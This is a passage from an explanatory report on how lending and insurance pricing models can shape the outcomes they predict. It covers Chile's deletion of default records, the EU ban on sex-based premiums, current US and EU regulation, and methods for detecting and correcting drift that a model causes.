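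Palit and colleagues describe the failure of equal approval rates as another case of the delayed impact that Liu and colleagues found, but the mechanism is different. In Liu and colleagues' model, the rule did harm by causing too much lending. In the simulation, the rule failed because it left women only slightly better off relative to men than pure profit-seeking did.

The simulation also can't show harm from too much lending, because defaulting has no consequences for the borrower. Each person's chance of default stays the same whether they are refused or given a loan. Palit and colleagues chose the formula for how refusals discourage applications instead of estimating it from real applicants. The lender also sees each applicant's sex, which US law wouldn't allow it to use. The results are therefore better evidence about how a learning system responds to different goals than about what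 a real bank's fairness rule would do.

### Chile's deletion of default records

In February 2012, Chile's Congress ordered credit bureaus to stop reporting the existing defaults of anyone whose defaults totaled less than 2.5 million pesos (about $5,000). The deletion covered 2.8 million people, or 21 percent of adults, and afterwards lenders couldn't use the bureaus' records to tell them apart from people who had never defaulted. *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (Liberman, Neilson and colleagues, 2018) studied the results using records of every bank borrower in the country.

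Banks still shared data on defaults on bank loans but lost information about other missed payments, such as those on department store cards. To estimate how this changed a bank's view of each customer, Liberman and colleagues trained one model to predict default using the deleted records and another without them. Predicted costs rose for 61 percent of people, mostly those with clean records, because they now looked the same as some people who had defaulted.

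The researchers then compared changes in borrowing between people whose predicted costs had changed and people whose predicted costs had not. As a check, they used groups from earlier periods, when no deletion had occurred.

| Group | Change in predicted cost | Change in borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| People who looked safer after the deletion | −29% | about +12% |
| People who looked riskier after the deletion | +22% | −6.4% |

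The second group was larger and had initially borrowed more per person, so the two groups' combined borrowing fell by 3.5 percent, or about $40 million over six months. Predicted costs rose most for people with good records who otherwise resembled defaulters because they were poorer, owned no home and borrowed little. The policy was intended to help poor people with bad records, but it reduced credit for poor people with good records, and borrowing among lower-income people as a whole fell by 4.2 percent.

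Liberman and colleagues had no data on the interest rates of individual loans, so it is uncertain how lenders repriced them. Lenders may have charged the second group more, offered them smaller loans or refused to lend to them. The researchers estimated the changes in predicted cost with their own models, and a bank's predictions may have changed by a different amount.

Liberman and colleagues estimate that the deletion reduced overall welfare under a range of assumptions about lenders' profit margins. They left out some possible benefits, such as better job prospects for people whose records were deleted and the reassurance that one bad year won't shut someone out of credit. They also found that the actual cost of lending changed little as people borrowed more or less, so there was no sign that easier credit made many former defaulters better risks.

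The deletion also had only a temporary effect, because it removed old defaults but let bureaus record new ones. Within three years, the number of people in the registry had almost returned to its earlier level. A lender that trained a model on data from just after the deletion would have underestimated how informative a clean record would soon become again.

The researchers also simulated removing the borrower's sex from lenders' data. Predicted costs rose more for women than for men, because women were lower-risk borrowers and could no longer benefit from that. European motor insurers faced the same problem when they had to stop using sex to set premiums.

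### The European ban on sex-based premiums

A 2004 EU directive banned insurers from charging men and women different premiums but let countries exempt differences supported by accurate statistics. In March 2011, the EU's highest court struck down the exemption in a case brought by the Belgian consumer group Test-Achats. Since December 21, 2012, insurers have had to ignore sex when pricing new contracts for individuals, including motor, life and health insurance.

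In an example with invented numbers, a motor insurer covers equal numbers of young men, who each cost €1,200 a year to insure, and young women, who each cost €800. With no other information, it charges everyone €1,000, so women pay 25 percent more than before and men 17 percent less.

Suppose half of these customers are engineers, 80 percent of them men, and the other half are nurses, 80 percent of them women. Occupation has no effect on how anyone drives. While the insurer priced on sex, occupation did not affect its model's predictions. When the insurer retrains the model without sex, the model predicts costs of €1,120 for engineers and €880 for nurses, and the insurer charges those amounts. Men now pay an average of €1,072 and women €928, so about a third of the original gap has returned. A female engineer pays €240 more than a male nurse, although she costs €400 less to insure.

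Ordinary retraining is enough to produce this, even if nobody at the insurer intends it. European Commission guidelines allow an insurer to use a factor correlated with sex if it is a real risk factor in its own right, such as engine size. Occupation in the example would fail that test, but an insurer would have to compare men and women within each occupation to find out.

Stephen McDonald, an economist at Newcastle University, found signs of this kind of change in British motor insurance, which the ban covered at the time. After the ban, quotes for young drivers in some mostly male occupations rose relative to quotes for those in mostly female ones. The study covered only a few occupations, so it shows that prices could shift this way but not how much of the old gap returned across the market. Average premiums are even harder to interpret. According to Confused.com, a price comparison website,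 the gap between British men's and women's average premiums was wider a few years after the ban than at its start, but men and women also differ in the cars they drive, how far they drive and how often they claim.

The ban also gave insurers a stronger reason to use telematics, or pricing based on recorded driving. A careful young woman who had lost her discount could earn a new one by letting the insurer monitor her driving, and a careful young man could earn one the same way. One British brand, Drive Like a Girl, sold such policies to both men and women. Telematics was already growing as devices became cheaper, so its growth after 2012 doesn't measure the ban's effect.

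Replacing sex with other inputs changes how customers can respond. A young man can't lower a premium based on his sex by driving better, but he can lower one based on braking and speed. Jin and Vasserman's American study suggests that monitored drivers do have fewer accidents. Other inputs let drivers lower their premiums without driving more safely, as when a driver whose job has two accurate titles gives the one with the cheaper quote. Whether the ban made driving safer therefore depends partly on which inputs insurers chose, and the ban left that choice to them.

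The rule's overall effect is hard to measure because, like the British loyalty-pricing ban, it applied to the whole market at once. Comparing men with women doesn't solve this, because the rule changed both groups' prices.

### What current law requires

Colorado has gone further than most US states in requiring insurers to test for unfair results. Its 2021 law bans unfair discrimination on grounds that include race, sex, religion and disability. National Law Review's *Colorado Prepares to Regulate AI and Big Data in Insurance* explains that the law covers insurers' algorithms and predictive models and the outside consumer data they use. According to Government Technology, insurers must show the state how they test their data and tools.

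Colorado's detailed regulation applied first to life insurers, and since October 2025 it has also covered private motor and health insurers. It requires them to document their tests for unfair discrimination and to keep monitoring models in use, including for drift. Many other states have followed a model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the association of state regulators. Colorado's approach goes further, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra.

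Connecticut's version of that bulletin, the Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024), says that existing laws against unfair discrimination apply to decisions insurers make with AI. Captive International's *Connecticut issues AI bulletin for insurers* adds that insurers should have a written program with monitoring and audits, and that those based in the state must certify their use of AI every year.

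A December 2026 proposal in Connecticut would go further by requiring insurers to keep testing the AI they use in underwriting and claims, and to have a way to halt its unauthorized actions (Rodriguez 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). Ongoing testing could show a gap between groups growing after a model comes into use, but to find out whether the model caused that growth, an insurer would also need to know how customers would have behaved at other prices. Regulators are still working out how to examine such systems, and Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports that the NAIC is widening a trial program for evaluating insurers' AI.

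US federal policy on lending has moved in the other direction. In April 2025, an executive order told agencies to give enforcement of disparate-impact rules low priority. The OCC stopped examining national banks for disparate impact that July. In November 2025, the CFPB proposed removing it from the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law against discrimination in lending. Lenders still can't use race or sex as an input, but these steps reduce the pressure on them to check whether their other inputs disadvantage protected groups. The bank regulators' guidance of April 2026 still encourages banks to monitor models after deployment, but it isn't binding and mainly concerns whether the models work as intended.

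The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. It does the same for AI that assesses individuals' risk and sets their premiums in life and health insurance, but not in motor or home insurance. Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their training data for bias and monitor the systems once they are in use. Lenders and insurers will have to assess how a system affects people's fundamental rights before they first use it. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027.

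The AI Act comes closest to addressing feedback. If a system continues to learn after its release, the developer must reduce the risk of "feedback loops", in which biased outputs influence later inputs. It isn't clear that this covers a lender that refits a fixed model once a year, although the Act's rules on training data also require developers to look for bias where a system's outputs affect its future inputs. Neither provision requires a lender to estimate how many defaults its own interest rates caused. A lender's model could pass an audit for equal accuracy across groups even if its predictions for one group were accurate because high rates caused the defaults.

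## Finding and correcting drift that a model has caused

Firms usually monitor a pricing model by comparing recent customers and their outcomes with the model's training data. This comparison can show that the data have changed, which is called drift, but not why. A rise in defaults could come from a recession or from the lender's own interest rates. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) points out that standard drift detectors can't distinguish between these causes. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) similarly argues that performance figures alone don't explain why a model is failing, and it classifies drift by cause.

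Monitoring sometimes misses the harm a model causes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that a medical model can harm a group of patients and still separate high-risk from low-risk patients well, because the harm makes its predictions come true. A credit score that causes defaults among low scorers can look more accurate for the same reason.

The medical paper also shows that if a model's forecasts match the actual rates both before and after deployment, using the model hasn't changed outcomes. Such a model is no use to a doctor, because the forecast was meant to improve treatment. A lender can still set prices with it, and the match is a welcome sign that those prices aren't causing defaults. But the check works only if the lender hasn't refitted the model, because refitting makes the forecasts match the outcomes again, whatever made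 the outcomes change.

### A new mix, a changed link or missing outcomes

Suppose a lender sorts borrowers into a safe band and a risky band, and its default rate changes from one year to the next.

| | Share in risky band | Default, safe band | Default, risky band | Default overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 50% | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| New mix of customers | 70% | 5% | 15% | 12% |
| Changed link | 50% | 5% | 19% | 12% |
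| Risky band refused | 0% | 5% | unknown | 5% |

A lender can't tell from its overall default rate whether the mix of borrowers has changed or the link between risk band and default has, but it can tell from the default rates within each band. If it starts refusing applicants in the risky band, its overall default rate halves and it stops learning anything about those applicants.

The table still doesn't show what caused each change. Safe borrowers may have left because the lender raised its prices or because a rival cut its own. A change in the link between features and outcomes counts as feedback-driven drift only if the use of the model caused it. The link can also appear to change when the mix of borrowers changes in ways the features don't capture. If the more careful borrowers in the risky band found cheaper loans elsewhere, the default rate in that band would rise even if the remaining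 borrowers behaved as before.

### Applicants whose outcomes nobody sees

Refusals can remove most of the evidence. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examined 390,644 applications made in 2012 to the US online lender LendingClub, which rejected 337,277 of them, or 86 percent. About 46 percent of all applicants had credit scores below 660, and none of them got a loan. The recorded features also differ between the two groups, since the file on rejected applications gives the amount requested, while the file on loans can show a smaller amount that the lender settled on.

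*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) has unusually good data on this problem, from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of the resulting loans, 66 percent went bad, compared with 39 percent of ordinary approved loans. A loan counted as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row. Monedo normally approved 20 to 40 percent of applicants, so the figures imply that roughly 73 to 84 percent of those it refused would have gone bad.

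The model was therefore right to refuse most of them, but Monedo would have misjudged its accuracy by testing it only on approved loans. On the random sample, a model trained on approved loans had an AUC (the ranking measure described earlier) of about 0.80. Estimates from approved loans alone were typically off by 0.12. Kozodoi and colleagues reduced this error to 0.01 by also using the refused applications. Their method uses an existing score to estimate each refused applicant's chance of default, and randomly draws an outcome from it. It then calculates the model's accuracy on all applicants, and averages the results over many draws.

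Guessing the missing outcomes helped much less when the guesses were used to train the model, a practice known as reject inference. Treating every refused applicant as a defaulter cut the AUC to 0.67. The best method, which added guesses for only a few selected applicants, raised it to 0.82. All these methods rely on assumptions about applicants whose repayment the lender never observed, and none shows how the price of a loan would have affected repayment.

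Approving some applicants at random gives the lender repayment records in place of guesses, but it is expensive. Monedo's random sample contained about 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary approvals would have. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes limiting the cost by approving only a fraction of the applicants within a set distance below the cutoff. The lender then learns whether its cutoff is slightly too high, but learns nothing about applicants far below it.

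This would be enough for the lender in the earlier example, which refused to lend to a group because it forecast a default rate of 16 percent, when the true rate would have been 12.4 percent. About 700 loans to that group would probably reveal the error.

### Varying prices at random

A firm can measure the effect of its prices by varying them at random among similar customers, as the lenders in South Africa and Mexico did, but the effects of small price changes are hard to detect. In the Mexican credit card trial, each extra percentage point of interest raised default by about 0.08 points. If a lender with similar customers, 19 percent of whom default, added one point to the rate for half of them and took one point off for the rest, the expected difference in default would be only 0.16 points. By a standard calculation, the lender would need about 940,000 customers in each half for an 80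 percent chance of detecting it. If each point of interest added 0.4 points of default instead, 38,000 in each half would be enough. An ordinary lender can therefore use small price changes to rule out strong feedback, but not to measure weak feedback.

Sharing results between firms may not help much. *A Theoretical Framework Bridging Model Validation and Loss Ratio in Insurance* (2025) says that insurers have to estimate the effect of price on demand separately for each product and company, using experiments, market research or past prices.

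Making some decisions at random can reduce a system's performance only slightly. *JUBILEE* (2026) simulated a debt collection system and made 8 percent of its decisions random. This lowered the system's score by about half a percent, although the simulation did not measure the effect on cash collected. Legal and reputational harm may be a bigger concern, especially in insurance, because of the rules against unfair discrimination. The South African lender made its experiment easier to defend by offering only discounts.

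Gower-Winter and colleagues designed a test specifically for drift that a model has caused. For some cases, it replaces the model's predictions with ones assigned in a checkerboard pattern, so that cases in one range of a feature get "will default" and cases in the next get "won't default". After a set number of cases, the test swaps the predictions. If people of a certain kind become more common whenever they receive a particular prediction, and less common after the swap, the predictions are probably responsible, because changes caused by something else, such as a recession, would not follow the checkerboard.

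In simulations with 100,000 cases each, the test usually detected strong feedback, but it did worse when the feedback was weak, the swaps were frequent or the ordinary model handled most cases. It also raised false alarms in up to 20 percent of runs, although its statistical threshold was 1 percent. A lender using it would have to treat some safe applicants as risky and some risky ones as safe. Because the test checks for changes in the kinds of cases that arrive, it could also miss feedback from a price that makes existing borrowers default.

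### Learning from recorded predictions

A firm may be able to learn about feedback from its ordinary records if it keeps the prediction it made for each customer. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, propose training a second model that takes both the customer's features x and the original prediction ŷ as inputs. Its purpose is to estimate

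M(x, ŷ) = the average outcome for people with features x if the firm sets their prediction to ŷ

With this function, a lender could forecast the effects of a new pricing model before deploying it. But recording predictions is not enough to estimate the function if the old model always gives the same prediction to people with the same features, because the lender never sees what would have happened to them under a different prediction.

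Suppose a lender's model gives each group of borrowers a forecast ŷ equal to a risk index x, and every forecast comes true. For a group with an index of 10 percent, three very different explanations fit the records equally well:

| What determines default | Default now | Default if the lender halves the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| x (no feedback) | 10% | 10% |
| 0.6x + 0.4ŷ | 10% | 8% |
| ŷ (the forecast decides everything) | 10% | 5% |

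More data of the same kind would never show which explanation is right. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this problem is general and give three conditions under which the effect of the predictions can be recovered.

If the predictions include some randomness, the lender can compare people who have the same features but received different predictions to see how the predictions affected them. It can draw conclusions only about predictions that the old model had some chance of giving those people. If a prediction affects people only through a decision such as the interest rate, the lender can use randomness in that decision instead, so it has a reason to record the rate as well as the prediction.

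A lender can also detect the effect of its forecasts if the model is more complicated than the real link between features and outcomes. For example, if default on its own would rise in a straight line with debt but the model's forecasts curve upwards, any curve in actual defaults must come from the forecasts. This requires no experiment, but the lender has to know that the direct link is straight. If it isn't, the lender will wrongly attribute the curve to its prices.

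The last condition is that predictions change in steps, as with Fannie Mae's fees, while the underlying risk changes smoothly. A jump in the default rate at a step then measures the effect of the prediction. Extending the result to people far from the step also requires assuming that the prediction has the same effect whatever a person's features are.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the approach on US census data, using formulas to generate the outcomes. When any of the conditions held, the second model forecast the results of a new model about as well as if it had trained on data from that new model. When none held, including the old predictions made the forecasts worse. Errors also grew as the new model differed more from the old one, so the researchers recommend changing models gradually.

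The approach assumes that predictions change outcomes but not features, which excludes gaming and changes in who applies. It also assumes that one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues thought regulation ruled out observing random interest rates, but the South African and Mexican trials show that some lenders could use them.

### Customers the model does not price

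If a firm can't set prices at random, it can compare its customers with similar people whom the model doesn't price. An insurer might introduce a new tariff in half its regions and keep the old one in the rest for a year. If claims fall by 6 percent where the tariff changed and 4 percent elsewhere, the tariff probably accounts for about 2 percentage points of the fall. Li and Zheng made this kind of comparison using China's staggered reform. *Black-box model risk in finance* (2021) suggests a similar check for trading, in which a firm runs simpler, hand-built strategies alongside a model and investigates whenever their results diverge.

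The comparison delays the firm's use of its new model. It fails if the two groups would have diverged anyway, or if the model also affects the group it doesn't price, for instance when customers who dislike the new prices move to another brand. A firm can partly check the comparison by repeating it for a period before the model changed, much as Rajan and colleagues tested their mortgage model on earlier loans.

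### Retraining and secrecy

Most firms respond to drift by retraining the model. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (2026) explains that short contracts push insurers to retrain often, but that each new version costs money and can differ so much from the last that the insurer rejects it. *Black-box model risk in finance* adds that regulation and cost can make continuous recalibration impossible in finance. Even when a firm can afford to retrain and the feedback is weak enough for retraining to converge, the resulting model is stable but not necessarily good.

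Retraining also makes it harder to say how certain a model's estimates are. A chance error in one year's model changes prices, which changes the customers whose records go into the next model. *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, in a version from November 2026, shows how to allow for this. For a model with one parameter, the rule is

uncertainty after this round = g² × uncertainty after the last round + this round's sampling error

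Uncertainty here means variance, and g is how far a small change in one model shifts the next. With no feedback, g is zero and only the latest sample contributes to the variance. If g stays at 0.57, the variance settles at about 1.5 times the sampling variance, so a correct confidence interval is 22 percent wider than the usual one.

The firm can estimate g by deploying slightly altered versions of its model and observing how the data change. This method needs one altered version for each parameter, so an insurer with 50 rating factors would need 50 slightly different tariffs, each with its own customers.

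The paper tested the method on a simulated lender that sets interest rates based on predicted default. Higher rates drive away low-risk borrowers, so the remaining pool becomes riskier. The table shows how often, across 10,000 simulations, the stable model fell within intervals designed to contain it 95 percent of the time.

| Method | Mild feedback | Strong feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Train once and stop | 82.0% | 4.4% |
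| Retrain, but ignore inherited error | 95.2% | 92.1% |
| Retrain and allow for inherited error | 95.2% | 96.6% |

The lender retrained for 6 rounds with mild feedback and 20 with strong feedback. In both cases, retraining mattered far more than the correction for inherited error. But the simulation changed only the mix of borrowers. The chance of default at each risk score stayed fixed, and the lender saw every borrower's outcome, so the study doesn't show how well the method handles self-fulfilling default or refusals.

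Secrecy reduces gaming, at least for a time, as Björkegren and colleagues' experiment showed. But it doesn't prevent self-fulfilling default, because borrowers must pay the higher rate whether or not they know how the lender chose it. It also keeps outside researchers from seeing the recorded predictions they would need to measure the problem.

### How credit modelers in Kenya handle drift

*Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) describes what modelers do in practice. It draws on the nine months Mwesigwa spent observing four credit-scoring startups in Nairobi in 2025, and on 32 interviews with people from startups, banks, telecom companies and regulators.

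Which data modelers choose depends heavily on what they can get. The telecom company Safaricom runs M-Pesa, the dominant mobile money service, and holds the best records of people's spending. Startups reconstruct those records by having their apps read the text messages that M-Pesa and banks send after each transaction. The results can be unreliable. For example, phone companies reissue unused numbers, so a number's new owner can be linked to a stranger's bad debts.

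New lenders have no repayment records, so they start with what one consultant called "expert guesswork". The largest startup's first model assumed that people with a lot of money passing through their accounts would repay, but only about 20 percent did. One of its modelers concluded that such people borrowed from five or six lenders at once and didn't much mind small penalties.

The startup now often gives doubtful applicants a lower credit limit instead of refusing them. Some lenders' limits start at less than a dollar. This is a cheap way to learn whether someone the lender would otherwise know nothing about repays, although repaying a dollar may be weak evidence that they would repay a hundred.

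Modelers think of drift mainly as borrowers changing their habits. One large bank updates its models of existing customers every month. A startup retrains less regularly because it trusts its assumptions about borrowers' psychology. Neither lender could tell from these updates whether its own credit limits and charges had changed borrowers' behavior.

The lenders pay more attention to gaming. Another bank found that customers were moving money through their accounts to raise their limits, so it based 85 percent of the score on credit bureau data and 15 percent on its own data. The startup treats it as suspicious if 20 applications come from one phone in ten days under four different numbers. But many poorer Kenyans share phones, so a rule against fraud can also penalize the people these lenders say they want to include.

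Staff at banks complained that models with excellent test results still led to high default rates. One product manager had seen scorecards with Gini coefficients of 0.80 to 0.85 lead to default rates of 15 to 30 percent. Mwesigwa and colleagues take this as a sign that the models performed worse than claimed. They may be right, but the Gini coefficient is a rescaled AUC (twice the AUC, minus one), so even an accurate one doesn't measure how many people will default.

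Mwesigwa and colleagues argue that lenders also make the world "safe for models" by pushing borrowers to behave as the models expect. One way is to report defaulters to credit bureaus. By 2020, the bureaus had negative records on more than 2.6 million people, about 15 percent of whom owed less than $2. A model trained on borrowers who face this threat may stop working when the threat is removed. The government's Hustler Fund, launched in 2022, didn't report defaulters and left gambling out of its score. Its default rate reached 68 percent. The Fund differed from other lenders in several ways, and many borrowers may have seen it as a political gift, so its losses don't show how much the threat of a bad record matters.

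### What is known about insurers

There seems to be no comparable study of an insurer's pricing team. The closest accounts are Jin and Vasserman's study of one American monitoring program and the FCA's 2019 report on pricing by British insurers, which constantly tested small price changes. If the insurers assigned those changes at random, they already have the data to estimate whether a higher premium makes people drive more carefully, report fewer accidents or leave. But insurers rarely publish such data, and the FCA describes how they used the tests to set margins, not whether they checked the effect on claims.
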